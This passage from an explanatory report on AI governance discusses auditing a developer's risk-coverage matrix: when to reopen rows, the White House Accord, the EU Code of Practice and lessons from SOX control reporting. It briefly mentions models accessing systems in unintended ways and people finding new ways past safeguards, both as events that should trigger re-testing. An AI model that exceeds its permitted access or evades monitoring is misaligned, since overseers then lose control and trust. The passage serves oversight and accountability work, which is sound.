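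At the invented developer, a reviewer without technical information could still find the rows that have no owner and commission a new list. She might be able to give reasonable assurance about some of the 34 rows that need only a control test. For the rows that depend on the model, she could give limited assurance at most, because she would see only summaries of the tests, not the transcripts. A short deadline also limits the assurance a reviewer can give. According to Gomez and colleagues, a rapid review takes six to eight weeks and provides only limited assurance.

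The reviewer's independence matters too. Employees who check their own company may seem to be judging their own work, while an outside firm may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues would require a cooling-off period before employees audit controls they helped design. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same concern about outside firms. She adds that a company and its evaluator can agree on a narrow scope, and customers may then mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules for her competitors, but the problem is real. The reviewer can reduce the problem by listing in her report every row she didn't examine.

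### When to reopen the matrix

Even a careful review describes the company at one moment. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers set clear criteria for when to update their risk management. Gomez and colleagues suggest some events that should lead to extra audits, including safety incidents, unexpected gains in capability, new kinds of jailbreak and releases without the required approval. The invented developer combines these with changes in how it uses its models:

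| Event | Rows to reopen | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| A capability score rises sharply or crosses a threshold | Every row linked to that capability | The capability evaluation with a second harness, then the safeguard evaluations that relied on the old score |
| The model gets a new tool or access to a new system | Rows on what the model could reach or change | Propensity evaluations with the new tool, and a test of the limits on access |
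| Staff start using the model for a new kind of work | Internal deployment, and the process that now uses the model | Propensity evaluations on that work, and a check that the monitors cover it |
| Somebody finds a new way past the safeguards | Every row that relies on the same safeguard | The safeguard evaluation, including variations on the new attack |
| An incident happens at the company | The rows that should have caught it, and all rows with the same control | The failed test after the repair, a search of old records for similar cases, and a live exercise |
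| Another developer reports an incident | Rows with a similar process or control | The control test that would have revealed the other developer's fault |
| Someone approves a release without the required signature | The release decision | A control test on all recent releases |

The row on other developers' incidents may take the least effort to follow. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its own evaluation records after OpenAI's disclosure.

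A reopened row doesn't count as covered until the new results arrive. Suppose the hypothetical developer gives its internal model access to staff email, and nine of the 50 covered rows depend on what the model can access. Coverage immediately falls from 50 of 58 (86%) to 41 of 58 (71%). The company doesn't need to repeat the tests for the other 41 rows, and the head of research engineering can see which rows need new results before she gives anyone else the new access.

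Managers who dislike seeing the coverage figure fall may decide that a change is too small to count, so it is safer if they don't make that decision. At the hypothetical developer, the software that grants access to systems also marks the linked rows as uncovered, so nobody has to remember to do it.

One good result after a repair may not be enough, as OpenAI's July repair showed. Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing more often for a while after a serious event, to confirm that the fix lasts before the company makes further changes.

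### The White House Accord

A reviewer may also ask whether any outside rule specifies the tests a developer must run. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company is to have: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

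These layers resemble the arrangements in company accounting, and a developer could use its matrix to organise all four. But the Accord doesn't list evaluations. It mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. Business Standard points out that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Desai adds that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, or what independence means.

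The wording also sets a fairly low bar for the auditor. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". In accounting terms, this covers whether a control operates but not whether it is well designed. The manager who saw only the total of each day's payments would have passed such an audit. An auditor could also confirm that every listed control operates without asking whether the list is complete. A company can still give its auditor a wider task, and a board committee that wants to know about coverage should insist on one.

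The companies have since agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement from 3 December reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting in place controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then.

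The deadline for hiring the auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards. The auditors could use that month to learn about the company, but they can't judge whether its controls meet a standard that doesn't exist yet. The deadlines also cover only teams, meetings and standards, not any particular evaluation.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The firm also describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. A developer that publicly claims to have covered its risks when it knows it hasn't might therefore face some legal risk under existing law, though the investigation has not established this.

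The government could provide a more independent check by testing models itself. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This raises the question of whether government evaluators, like private ones, can report results that the people above them don't want.

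### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to specifying evaluations. Companies that sign it must assess the four systemic risks it lists, and they commit to evaluations that are at least state of the art. The Code gives examples of methods, such as red teaming, task-based tests and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. The company still chooses the tests, the number of tasks and, in large part, what result would be unacceptable. Neither the Code nor the Accord would lead the invented developer to run 500 impossible tasks or plant flaws in its code reviews.

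The Code is more specific about responsibility. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment requires a company to define, assign and document who assesses its processes for managing systemic risk. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company may use its own auditors, outsiders or both. A reviewer could ask for the documented assignment at the start, since it names the person who should be able to defend the coverage claim.

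### What happened in finance

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required American public companies to report on their internal controls, and researchers have been able to check some of those reports afterwards. When a company corrects its published accounts (a restatement), the error sometimes turns out to have come from a weak control that management should have reported.

*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that had control weaknesses and later restated their accounts. Only a minority acknowledged the weaknesses while their accounts were wrong, and that share declined over time. Larger companies, companies that needed outside capital, and clients of the largest audit firms were less likely to report a weakness. Because the sample contains only companies that later restated, it can't show how common this failure to report is among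 all companies with weak controls.

Companies may not have benefited from reporting their weaknesses honestly, either. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found little evidence that companies suffered for failing to report. After a restatement, lawsuits and changes of management were more likely at companies that had reported their weaknesses beforehand, possibly because an earlier report makes it harder for managers to claim that they didn't know.

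There is also evidence that reporting helped. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality*, studied accruals, the parts of the accounts that depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Companies that reported weak controls had less reliable accruals. When auditors confirmed that a company had fixed its weaknesses, its accruals improved compared with those of companies that hadn't. The companies that fixed their weaknesses may also have been better managed in other ways, which could explain some of the improvement.

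The discouraging findings probably carry over to AI more easily than the encouraging one. Leading AI developers are large, need a lot of outside capital and have strong reasons to present their testing as complete. Public companies stayed silent even though the law required them to report, and the Accord is only voluntary. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed and embarrassing accounts of their incidents, so they are evidently willing to admit some failures after the event, though it is harder to admit a weakness before anything has gone wrong.

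The benefit found in finance depended on conditions that AI developers mostly lack. Thousands of companies publish accounts every year under the same rules, so researchers can compare companies that repaired their controls with those that didn't. Only a few companies develop frontier models, they have no agreed measure of how safe a release was, and their controls may change before anyone can see whether they worked.

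Regulators or researchers could still start collecting a similar record. Each time a developer disclosed an incident, they could check the developer's last coverage statement and note whether the risk issue was listed, whether it was counted as covered, and on what evidence. Developers would have to give someone a dated copy of the matrix before each release, because a row added after an incident is very weak evidence of what they had covered beforehand.
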